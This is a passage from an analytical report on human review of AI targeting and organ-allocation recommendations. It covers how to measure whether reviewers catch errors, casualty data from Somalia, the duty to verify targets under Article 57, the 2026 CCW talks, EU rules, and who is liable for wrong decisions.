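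Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, reports that armed forces are bringing AI into decisions about whom to target and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. Weighing that harm is a clear example of the judgment that Wood and Rebera want people to exercise, but a commander in a hurry can easily skip it and still approve a strike.

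How much training can achieve depends on how many targets anyone has time to check:

share of errors caught = share of errors that someone has time to check × share of those that the check reveals

Suppose 20 analysts each work eight hours a day and a proper check takes two hours. They can check 80 targets a day. If there are 1,000 targets and the analysts choose among them at random, they will see, on average, 8% of the errors. If they recognise half of the errors they see, they catch 4% of the total. Training that raises the share they recognise to 90% increases the errors caught to about 7%. With 340 targets, the same trained team catches about 21%.

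Choosing the right cases to check helps more than either change alone. In the earlier invented list of 1,000 entries, 200 were out of date and contained nine of the ten errors. If the trained team spent all its time on those 200, it would catch about 32% of the errors, even on the busiest day. With 250 analysts, the team could check every target, and the share of errors caught would depend almost entirely on the analysts' skill.

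The team of 20 still leaves 920 targets unchecked on the first day, including 120 of the out-of-date entries. Better training would reduce that number only if it made the checks faster. Someone with authority over the campaign has to decide whether to delay strikes on the unchecked targets until the team has reviewed them.

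## Monitoring review once the system is in use

An organisation that has tested its reviewers and given them time and authority still has to find out whether they keep catching errors in daily work. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, because the software usually logs each acceptance and refusal. But the rate alone is very little evidence of how well people review, since they may accept nearly everything either because the machine is nearly always right or because they have stopped checking its recommendations.

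### The same override rate, with opposite results

Two invented targeting cells each review 1,000 recommendations and reject 20.

| | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 18 | 4 |
| Sound ones rejected | 2 | 16 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong ones approved | 2 | 196 |

Cell A has a good machine and attentive reviewers. Cell B has a bad machine, and its reviewers would have done as well by rejecting one recommendation in 50 at random. The override rate combines three quantities:

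override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the catch rate, and f is the share of sound recommendations that reviewers reject. Many combinations of e, c and f give 2%.

A change in the rate at which reviewers reject recommendations is worth investigating. If the rate halves in the month after a supplier replaces a model, either the new model is better or the reviewers are checking less carefully. Differences between reviewers can also be informative if the organisation assigns cases at random, because everyone then faces about the same share of errors. A reviewer who rejects 1% of recommendations and one who rejects 10% are clearly working differently, though the rates don't show which is right.

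Data Protection Report (2019) summarises early advice from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. Without the second condition, organisations following the advice would flag both cells.

### Separating skill from strictness

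*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI as a signal-detection task, in which a person looks for signs of a problem among many cases without one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses the same theory to separate a reviewer's ability to tell errors from correct outputs from the amount of evidence the reviewer wants before deciding. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formula for that ability, called sensitivity or d′:

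d′ = Φ⁻¹(c) − Φ⁻¹(f)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Cell A has a d′ of about 4.2, while Cell B has a d′ of 0 because it rejects sound and wrong recommendations equally often.

Suppose one analyst catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of sound recommendations, while another catches 80% and rejects 14%. Both have a d′ of about 1.9, so neither is better at recognising errors, and the second is stricter. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the stricter analyst catches ten more errors and rejects about 86 more sound recommendations. The stricter standard is worthwhile if approving a wrong target does more than about nine times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. An organisation that wanted the first analyst to be stricter would need to change the analyst's instructions rather than provide training in image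 recognition.

The theory also implies how strict a reviewer should be. A reviewer should refuse when the evidence is more than β\* times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a sound one, where

β\* = (sound recommendations ÷ wrong ones) × (harm of a wrongful refusal ÷ harm of a missed error)

With 950 sound recommendations and 50 wrong ones, the first ratio is 19. If a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target, β\* is about 0.19, and the analyst should refuse unless the evidence favours the target being valid by more than about five to one. If the two harms were equal, as they might be for some kidney offers, β\* would be 19, and the surgeon should refuse only on strong evidence that the recommendation is wrong. An organisation therefore cannot adopt another field's override rate as its norm.

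### How many planted errors are enough

All these calculations require knowing which recommendations were wrong. One way to know is to plant errors by giving reviewers a mix of sound recommendations and deliberately wrong ones.

If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, the observed catch rate is 75%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 53% to 89%, so they might be missing anywhere from one error in nine to nearly half. If they catch 150 of 200, the interval narrows to about 69% to 80%. If the organisation had set a minimum catch rate of 70% beforehand, even 150 of 200 would not quite establish that reviewers meet it.

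Detecting a decline also requires large test sets. If a reviewer catches 150 of 200 errors in one set and 130 of 200 in the next, the fall is unlikely to be chance. With sets of 20, catches would have to fall from 15 to about eight to give similar confidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that a single test item often contains so few errors that a reviewer catches all or none of them, which makes d′ infinite. A standard correction is to add half a catch and one error, which turns four out of four into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%, but pooling several tests is better.

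The result applies only to the kinds of error the organisers thought of planting. Reviewers who catch every outdated photograph may still miss a phone that a militant has handed to a relative. Organisers may also plant errors that are too easy to catch, since they need to be certain of the correct answer.

Someone has to act when monitoring shows a bad result. EDPS (2026), a checklist from the European Union's data protection supervisor, advises more formal and robust oversight for riskier systems. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the things it asks for include performance indicators, analysis of the causes of failures, and authority for operators to override or suspend the system.

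### Why exercises are safer than live tests

If a false target is planted in a live targeting system to test analysts, somebody may strike it. When the analyst misses it, civilians depend on later safeguards, which can also fail. In Kunduz, the no-strike list never reached the aircraft that attacked the hospital. Staff may also copy the false entry into another database before the people running the test remove it. In organ allocation, a false biopsy result planted in a live kidney offer could make a surgeon refuse a good organ. Reviewers who know that errors are planted may also dismiss a real error as a test.

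The ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. Such exercises are reasonable where nobody acts on the decision until the organisers have revealed the test, but too dangerous where a mistake could kill someone within minutes.

Exercises on a separate copy of the system avoid the danger. Analysts can work through old cases whose correct answers investigators have since established, under the time limits of a normal shift. The organisers should tell them that it is an exercise but not which cases contain errors. Famous cases such as Minab are of little use because analysts would recognise them. Analysts will probably take more care when they know they are being tested, so they are likely to catch a larger share of errors in an exercise than at work.

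### Re-examining real decisions

Blind re-review measures performance on real work. A second analyst re-examines a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's recommendation or the first analyst's decision, using new evidence where possible. The sample must include approvals, because they contain the machine errors that the first analyst missed.

Suppose analysts have approved 950 of 1,000 recommendations and refused 50. The second analyst re-examines all 50 refusals and 100 of the approvals, and finds that the machine was wrong in 20 of the refusals and five of the approvals. Five in 100 approvals implies that about 48 wrong recommendations got through. The estimated catch rate is then:

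20 ÷ (20 + 47.5) = 30%

The sample contained only five missed errors, so the estimates are very uncertain. The true share of missed errors among approvals could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, which puts the catch rate between about 16% and 50%.

The second analyst's mistakes can distort the result badly when errors are rare. An analyst who wrongly doubts 5% of sound targets would object to about five of the 100 approvals even if all were sound. A third person should therefore settle each disagreement using additional evidence. If both analysts rely on the same old photograph, the catch rate will look too high.

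For planned strikes, re-review is most valuable before the attack, when an objection can still save lives. The ICO's guidance recommends logging reviewers' challenges and overrides, with the reasons for them, and having a way to overturn decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable. Re-review should also cover a sample of what the machine did not flag, because omission errors do not appear in a log of recommendations.

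### Time per decision

Time records can show that a proper check did not happen. If comparing two images takes several minutes, an approval after 20 seconds did not include that comparison, unless someone had made it earlier. Average review time can hide these quick approvals, since nine of 20 seconds each and one of 57 minutes average six minutes. Reporting how many decisions took less time than the necessary checks is better.

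According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a former head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, said Maven could support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The hourly figure may describe the software's capacity rather than the pace of any actual team. A log of real decisions would show whether any team has worked at that rate.

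A long review time does not prove that the analyst was careful. An analyst may leave a case open during a phone call, and requiring a minimum review time would encourage this. Records of which images and reports the analyst opened are more useful, although they can't show what the analyst noticed.

### What happened after the decision at Barisha

At Barisha, Maven's detector correctly picked out a vehicle. The disputed judgment came afterwards, when people decided that the men inside were hostile. A log of accepted and rejected detections would show the case as a success, so monitoring has to follow a recommendation through to its consequences.

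The US military's assessment of June 2020 is a poor record of those consequences. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which suggested weapons in the van, but the assessment could not establish what had exploded. A defence official had initially said that the van fired on US helicopters, but according to an internal email obtained by NPR, no shots came from it. The assessment also recommended a top-secret annex giving the intelligence that the men were combatants, if such intelligence existed. Central Command later found no record that anyone had produced the annex.

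Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon legal adviser, told NPR that the assessment focused on whether the troops had acted reasonably given what they knew, and did not properly examine whether they had mistaken civilians for combatants. Whether troops acted reasonably matters when deciding whether to punish them, but an organisation can learn how often its targeting goes wrong only by checking whether they misidentified the people they targeted.

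The survivor's lawyers have receipts showing that he was transporting olives in the days before the strike. NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024) reports that Central Command was then close to finishing a new review, which would make a "final determination" of the men's status. Without the review's results, the strike should count in the statistics as unresolved, not as a correct decision.

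The military doesn't reliably record whether software was involved either, as its uncertainty about the 2024 strikes in Iraq showed. Central Command's chief technology officer had said that Maven helped identify targets, and the military later accepted that one of the strikes had killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson initially told Airwars there was no indication AI had been used in that strike.

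Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments, says that the assessments have not examined the technology used to select the target. Recording the use of AI looks feasible, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence, and staff could copy that disclosure into the file for each strike.

### Somalia before and after Maven

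Without such records, outsiders can only compare periods. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, does this for Somalia. Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, and Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, and the last row of the table is based on them.

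| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

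Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and accepts that other factors contributed to the rise. The most important was probably a change in the rules. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general who led US special operations in Africa at the time, says in The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) that the change led to strikes that would not previously have gone ahead. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

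The increase in strikes appears to have begun before Maven. The Intercept's earlier report counts 14 strikes in 2016, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Its count is narrower than the new analysis's, but together they suggest that most of the 64 strikes before Maven took place in 2017. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, an archive of reporting by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, records that strikes in Yemen and Somalia combined more than tripled in Trump's first year, which was nearly over when Maven arrived.

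This also makes the looser rules a less likely explanation for the higher rate of deaths per strike, because many of the strikes before Maven probably took place under the same rules. A fairer test would compare the months between March and December 2017 with the year that followed. But each period may have had only a few dozen strikes, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Strikes carried out after Maven arrived did not necessarily use it. The special operators disconnected the software at first, and nobody outside the military knows which later strikes used it.

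The casualty figures have weaknesses too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria for including strikes risk blaming the United States for attacks by others, while narrow ones could miss covert American strikes. The two minimums in the table add up to 104 deaths in four years. But in February 2020, Airwars gave a minimum of only 71 since 2007, counting only cases that the military had confirmed or that had at least two credible sources. The new analysis probably includes claims with weaker support, or deaths that Airwars learned of later. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so a change in how thoroughly people looked could have affected the trend.

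The analysis is good evidence against the claim that civilian harm fell once Maven was in Somalia. It cannot show that AI caused the rise, or rule out that Maven prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven is critical to protecting civilians in war. To support that claim, the military would need to publish which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes made without it under the same rules.

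The US military's own casualty counts are unlikely to settle the matter. By February 2020 its Africa Command had admitted killing two civilians in Somalia. It had assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. It said this was partly because it could not reach areas held by the militant group al-Shabaab. The command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). The Pentagon still publishes an annual total, and acknowledged killing 153 civilians worldwide in 2025. Zahn and colleagues (2026) write in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that it has not accounted for dozens of other victims.

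### What transplant records add, and what they miss

Transplant services keep much better records. The US network logs offers, acceptances and refusals, and tracks whether transplanted kidneys work and patients survive. A hospital can therefore review its refusals as well as its acceptances. For each refusal, it can find out whether the patient later received another kidney, is still waiting or has died, and what happened to the kidney it turned down.

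Suppose a hospital refused 100 kidneys. Other hospitals transplanted 70 of them, of which 63 still worked after a year, and nobody used the other 30. The share of refused kidneys that were good enough to last a year is then between 63%, if none of the unused kidneys would have worked, and 93%, if all of them would have. The records can't narrow that range, but the true figure is probably nearer the lower end, since surgeons elsewhere also refused those 30.

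A kidney that worked elsewhere may still have been wrong for the first hospital's patient, who might have been older, harder to match or about to receive a better offer. To judge the refusal fairly, reviewers need the surgeon's reason at the time and a comparison with similar patients whose surgeons accepted. Reviewers can also wrongly fault a sensible acceptance because the transplant failed.

Reviewers have no refusal to examine when the surgeon never saw an offer. A filter may have hidden it, or a procurement organisation may have offered the organ out of sequence without telling the hospitals it skipped. A refusal that looks too cautious may also have been correct, because the organ had damage that the registry does not record. A hospital could recover some of this missing information by keeping the photographs and biopsy results for a random sample of refused kidneys and asking a second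 surgeon to judge them blind.

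## What the law requires and who answers for a wrong decision

Monitoring can show that reviewers are letting errors through, but not whether anyone broke a rule or owes the victims anything. In targeting, the main legal duty predates the software by decades. In transplantation, the body that writes and runs the ranking has duties separate from those of the surgeon who accepts or declines an organ offer.

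### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. In case of doubt, the treaty requires them to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a school is not in military use. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty, but the duty to verify is widely regarded as customary law, which binds every state.

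Article 57 covers every attack, whether an analyst, Lavender or the weapon itself picked the target. Because it applies to planners, it also covers the officer who lowers a threshold or reuses an old database. It does not specify a required number of sources, a minimum review time or a test of the software.

How much checking the law requires depends on the word "feasible". Britain declared on ratifying the treaty that it means whatever is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide can do very little. The duty is harder to judge when an army attacks so many targets that nobody has time to check them. If haste counts as a circumstance, commanders can reduce their duty by attacking faster. That reading is hard to defend for fixed buildings, because planners choose how many to attack and could wait.

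A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal took a similar view. It called the duty high but not absolute, and wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence. Yet it recommended no criminal investigation of the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It thought the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target, or senior leaders for being given wrong information by another agency.

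### Rules written for military AI

The Pentagon rewrote Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, and Kahn and colleagues still cited that version as US policy in May 2026. The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Most new weapons that select and attack targets by themselves need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive governs weapon systems, so it doesn't regulate Maven when the software only proposes targets for a person to approve.

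The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train people who use or approve military AI, partly to reduce automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it is not legally binding.

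States have also spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, its expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries backed the text. The text defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

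According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. The definition excludes a system that attacks a particular formation chosen by personnel, but includes one that receives only a category of target and determines which objects belong to it.

Maven and Lavender therefore seem to fall outside the definition when a person must approve each target, however briefly. But Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, while the final text covers components "operating together". Software that can feed targets to an autonomous weapon might therefore count as part of it, and might need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. The chair maintained that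 the new wording meant the same as the old.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft from the previous December, called for understandable interfaces, measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias, and limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and number of attacks. The group changed the text considerably before adopting it. In the transcript of a later meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complains that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

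The elements are not binding, and the review conference in November did not begin negotiations on a treaty. By the middle of the conference week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the CCW works by consensus. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding.

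| Rule | Software that proposes targets to a person | Weapons that select targets themselves | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Covered, as part of any attack | Covered | Binding on parties; the duty to verify is widely accepted as custom |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Not covered by itself | Covered | Binding within the Pentagon |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Covered | Covered | None |
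| CCW elements, 2026 | Probably covered only if the software can work with a weapon that needs no human intervention | Covered | None |

### Rules for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some clinical software. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. In 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer or the user has little time.

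A surgeon can trace a KDPI back to facts about the donor, so software that displayed the score with those facts would have a good case for meeting this condition. XGBoost, the complex model in the kidney study, would have a weaker one. However, the condition requires only that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, whether or not they do. The FDA does not regulate software that qualifies as a device, so the surgeon may be the only remaining check on it.

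Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Another article requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

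In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act puts too much of this duty on providers, who develop the systems. Providers must make awareness of automation bias possible, for example with an on-screen warning, but the bias also depends on the setting in which people work, including how much time a surgeon has, which only the hospital can change. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness requirement to be difficult to enforce. That seems right, since a reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still follow a wrong recommendation.

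In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the human oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to an army's targeting software. The Act also probably does not cover allocation rules that people wrote by hand, such as Eurotransplant's.

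EU data protection law may cover some rankings that the AI Act does not. It restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, having someone approve every ranking without question would not by itself exempt a transplant service from these restrictions.

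### The duties of transplant bodies

US regulations require the OPTN's allocation policies to rest on sound medical judgment, seek the best use of donated organs, and preserve a transplant programme's right to decline an offer. The law therefore protects the surgeon's authority to refuse, which is one of the conditions for meaningful review, but it does not require anyone to measure whether surgeons refuse the right kidneys.

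In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 generally prohibits public services from discriminating against adults because of age unless the treatment is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. NHSBT must also consider how its policies affect different groups. The Transplant Benefit Score could be lawful under this test if age predicts death on the waiting list. But NHSBT would need evidence for the size of the effect, and the Edinburgh comparison gives reason to doubt it.

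### Whether trusting a machine can be a war crime

Suppose a drone mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle. In one version, the drone needs an operator's permission to fire, and the operator gives it. In another, it attacks unless the operator intervenes, and the operator does nothing. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, uses such cases to ask whether the operator has committed a war crime. The answer depends mainly on what the law requires the accused to have known or intended, called the mental element.

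The International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires intent and knowledge to convict. For the crime of attacking civilians, the prosecution must show that the accused meant civilians to be the object of the attack. An operator who believes a machine that wrongly labels a civilian car as military lacks that intent. ICC judges have sometimes inferred intent from the indiscriminate nature of an attack, but the accused must at least have known that civilians were in the target area.

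The operator could plead a mistake of fact. Under the ICC's rules, the mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable, although a very unreasonable belief may be evidence that the accused is lying. The mistake must also change the nature of the act, so an operator who meant to kill one civilian and killed another has no defence.

Coco considers whether "wilful blindness" could substitute for knowledge. Wilful blindness means suspecting the truth and deliberately not checking, in order to deny knowledge later. No ICC judgment has accepted this substitute, and even if one did, the intent to attack civilians could still be missing.

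A separate crime covers attacks on military targets that cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. Prosecutors need not show that the accused wanted the harm, but they must show that the accused judged it excessive. An operator who accepts the software's estimate has probably made no such judgment.

Other courts have used a lower standard. The Yugoslav tribunal required only recklessness, which means foreseeing that civilians may be hit and accepting the possibility. National law could go further and punish negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The table applies Coco's analysis to a reviewer who approves a strike on a civilian.

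| The reviewer's state of mind | ICC intent | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the target was a civilian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saw a real risk of error and accepted it | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if the risk was unjustifiable |
| Missed a risk that a careful reviewer would have noticed | No | No | Yes |
| Had no reason to doubt the machine | No | No | No |

A reviewer with the strong form of automation bias, who sees contrary evidence but defers to the machine anyway, may be reckless. One with the weak form never looks for contrary evidence and is at most negligent. If only intent and recklessness are crimes, a reviewer who avoids the evidence is therefore safer from prosecution than one who examines it. This bad incentive is probably the best reason to consider Coco's proposal for a lesser offence based on negligence.

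Coco's analysis concerns one operator and one attack. The officers who adopted Lavender's lists reportedly believed about 10% of the names were wrong. At that error rate, and if nobody removed the errors, the chance that 44 strikes on listed names would all hit real militants was under 1% (0.9⁴⁴). The officer approving one name could think the target was probably a militant, but whoever approved the policy could be almost certain it would kill people who were not. It is unclear whether a court would add up strikes in this way. Even if it did, the accused could reply that foreseeing mistakes is different from meaning to attack civilians.

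### Commanders, developers and states

Commanders are criminally responsible if they failed to act when they knew, or in the ICC's system should have known, that their forces were committing crimes. This rule may not reach those who set the pace or the threshold because, as Coco points out, it normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the operator lacked the necessary intent, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Two scholars Coco cites, Buchan and Tsagourias, would let a prohibited act by a machine meet this requirement, but Coco finds no support for this in case law.

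Military discipline does not have the same gap, because US military law punishes dereliction of duty even when it is negligent. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the Pentagon disciplined 16 people, including a general, but prosecuted nobody. It reasoned that the personnel had not known they were attacking a hospital and that war crimes are typically intentional.

Weapons suppliers have strong protection from lawsuits in the United States. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and companies that had helped build the Vincennes's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, because US law bars suits over the military's combat activities. A supplier of targeting software would probably rely on that decision.

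Makers of civilian software are more exposed to liability. A revised EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. But if the software was right about the donor and the surgeon misread the result, the claim is against the surgeon or hospital.

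The usual civil standard for surgeons is negligence, which broadly depends on whether a competent surgeon would have made the same decision. Neither following the software nor overruling it is a complete defence. A hospital can be liable for its employees and for its own failures, such as giving reviewers no training. Harm from a refused kidney is much harder to prove than harm from a bad transplant, because the patient would have to learn of the offer, then show that a competent surgeon would have accepted it and that they would have been better off.

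States must compensate for violations of the law of war by their armed forces, even if no individual is proven to have committed a crime. In practice, they often pay without admitting a violation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without accepting legal liability. After the Kunduz airstrike, it offered about $6,000 for each person killed. State liability is the simplest route in principle because it doesn't depend on what any individual believed, but it gives survivors little if the state decides for itself whether it did anything wrong.

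### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who had little control over an automated system often take the blame for its failures. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

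One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A misleading indicator light led operators to think that an open valve had closed, yet they received much of the blame. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable readings. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that the operators in these cases were blamed out of proportion to the control they had, not that they did everything right.

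Coco worries that the nearest person will escape punishment, while Elish worries that they will be punished too harshly. They can both be right, because an operator can lose a career even if no court could convict them. The military cases only partly support Elish. After the Belgrade strike, the CIA dismissed one mid-level officer and reprimanded six other people, although military planners had also failed to verify the target. But the dismissed officer had helped to choose the target, rather than only giving the last approval. After Kunduz, those disciplined included a general.

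Elish's argument is strongest where an organisation gives a reviewer 20 seconds and one database label, then calls that person the safeguard. An offence of negligence aimed only at such reviewers would make the problem worse and encourage them to refuse sound recommendations to protect themselves. A fairer rule would make people answer for what they controlled: the analyst for the check, the commander for the number of targets and the threshold, and the supplier for known faults it did not disclose.

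### Relying on existing law

Russia and Turkey argue that the law of war already covers these weapons. In the United Nations transcripts, Russia says that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, and Turkey says that the new elements create no standards beyond existing law. The best argument for this position is that Article 57 applies to any technology, including decision-support systems that the CCW's definition largely leaves out. Detailed rules about software may soon be outdated. The failures in Belgrade and Kunduz also happened without AI, so a law about AI would not have prevented them.

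Supporters of this position must show that someone is held responsible when verification fails. Coco's analysis casts doubt on whether criminal law can do this, and discipline and compensation depend on the state investigating itself. The unpublished inquiry into the Minab strike weakens their case. A state could strengthen it by publishing its investigations, including what the reviewers saw and what happened to the officers who set the pace.

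### Banning some uses

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon that targets people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks. Such a weapon would have to recognise civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

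The limit on objects accounts for changes in how an object is used. A civilian bus may carry troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, while a tank remains a military object. A ban is also easier to state than a standard for good review, and it does not depend on anyone paying attention during a battle. The ICRC renewed its call on 3 December, after the review conference, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

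Supporters of a ban must show that no practical safeguard could make the prohibited weapons acceptable, and that other states would comply. They must also address software that leaves the final approval to a person. The ICRC's proposed ban would not stop an officer from approving names on a list like Lavender's after spending 20 seconds on each. An army could comply with the ban by adding such an officer to an autonomous weapon. Prohibiting such attacks would require a different rule, such as a ban on attacking a person whose only link to the enemy is a machine's score. Supporters of that rule would have to show that analysts choosing targets without the score would make fewer or less harmful mistakes.

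### Imposing detailed duties of review

A third approach is to turn "everything feasible" into specific duties. For a planned strike on a building, these could include a recent image, a second source not derived from the first, and a hold that only a named superior can lift. A hospital could be required to record when each result arrived and to re-examine a sample of refusals.

The best argument for specific duties is that they apply directly to decision-support systems and are easier to enforce than rules about a reviewer's state of mind. An investigator may never learn whether an officer honestly believed a label, but can find out whether anyone opened a recent image. Such duties can also apply to the people who decide how many targets to attack.

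Coco would consider requiring operators to explain fully why they accepted a machine's choice, but such explanations, like any written reasons, can become a formality. Supporters must therefore show, in exercises with known errors, that a proposed duty makes reviewers catch more of them without rejecting too many sound recommendations. They must also show that reviewers would still follow it when they are busy. If commanders may waive the duty whenever time is short, it will add little to Article 57, but an absolute rule could leave a crew unable to stop an incoming missile. The strictest duties therefore belong on planned strikes against fixed targets, where delay usually does the least harm. Someone outside the chain of command would also need access to the records, because otherwise only the officers who might have skipped a check could report it.
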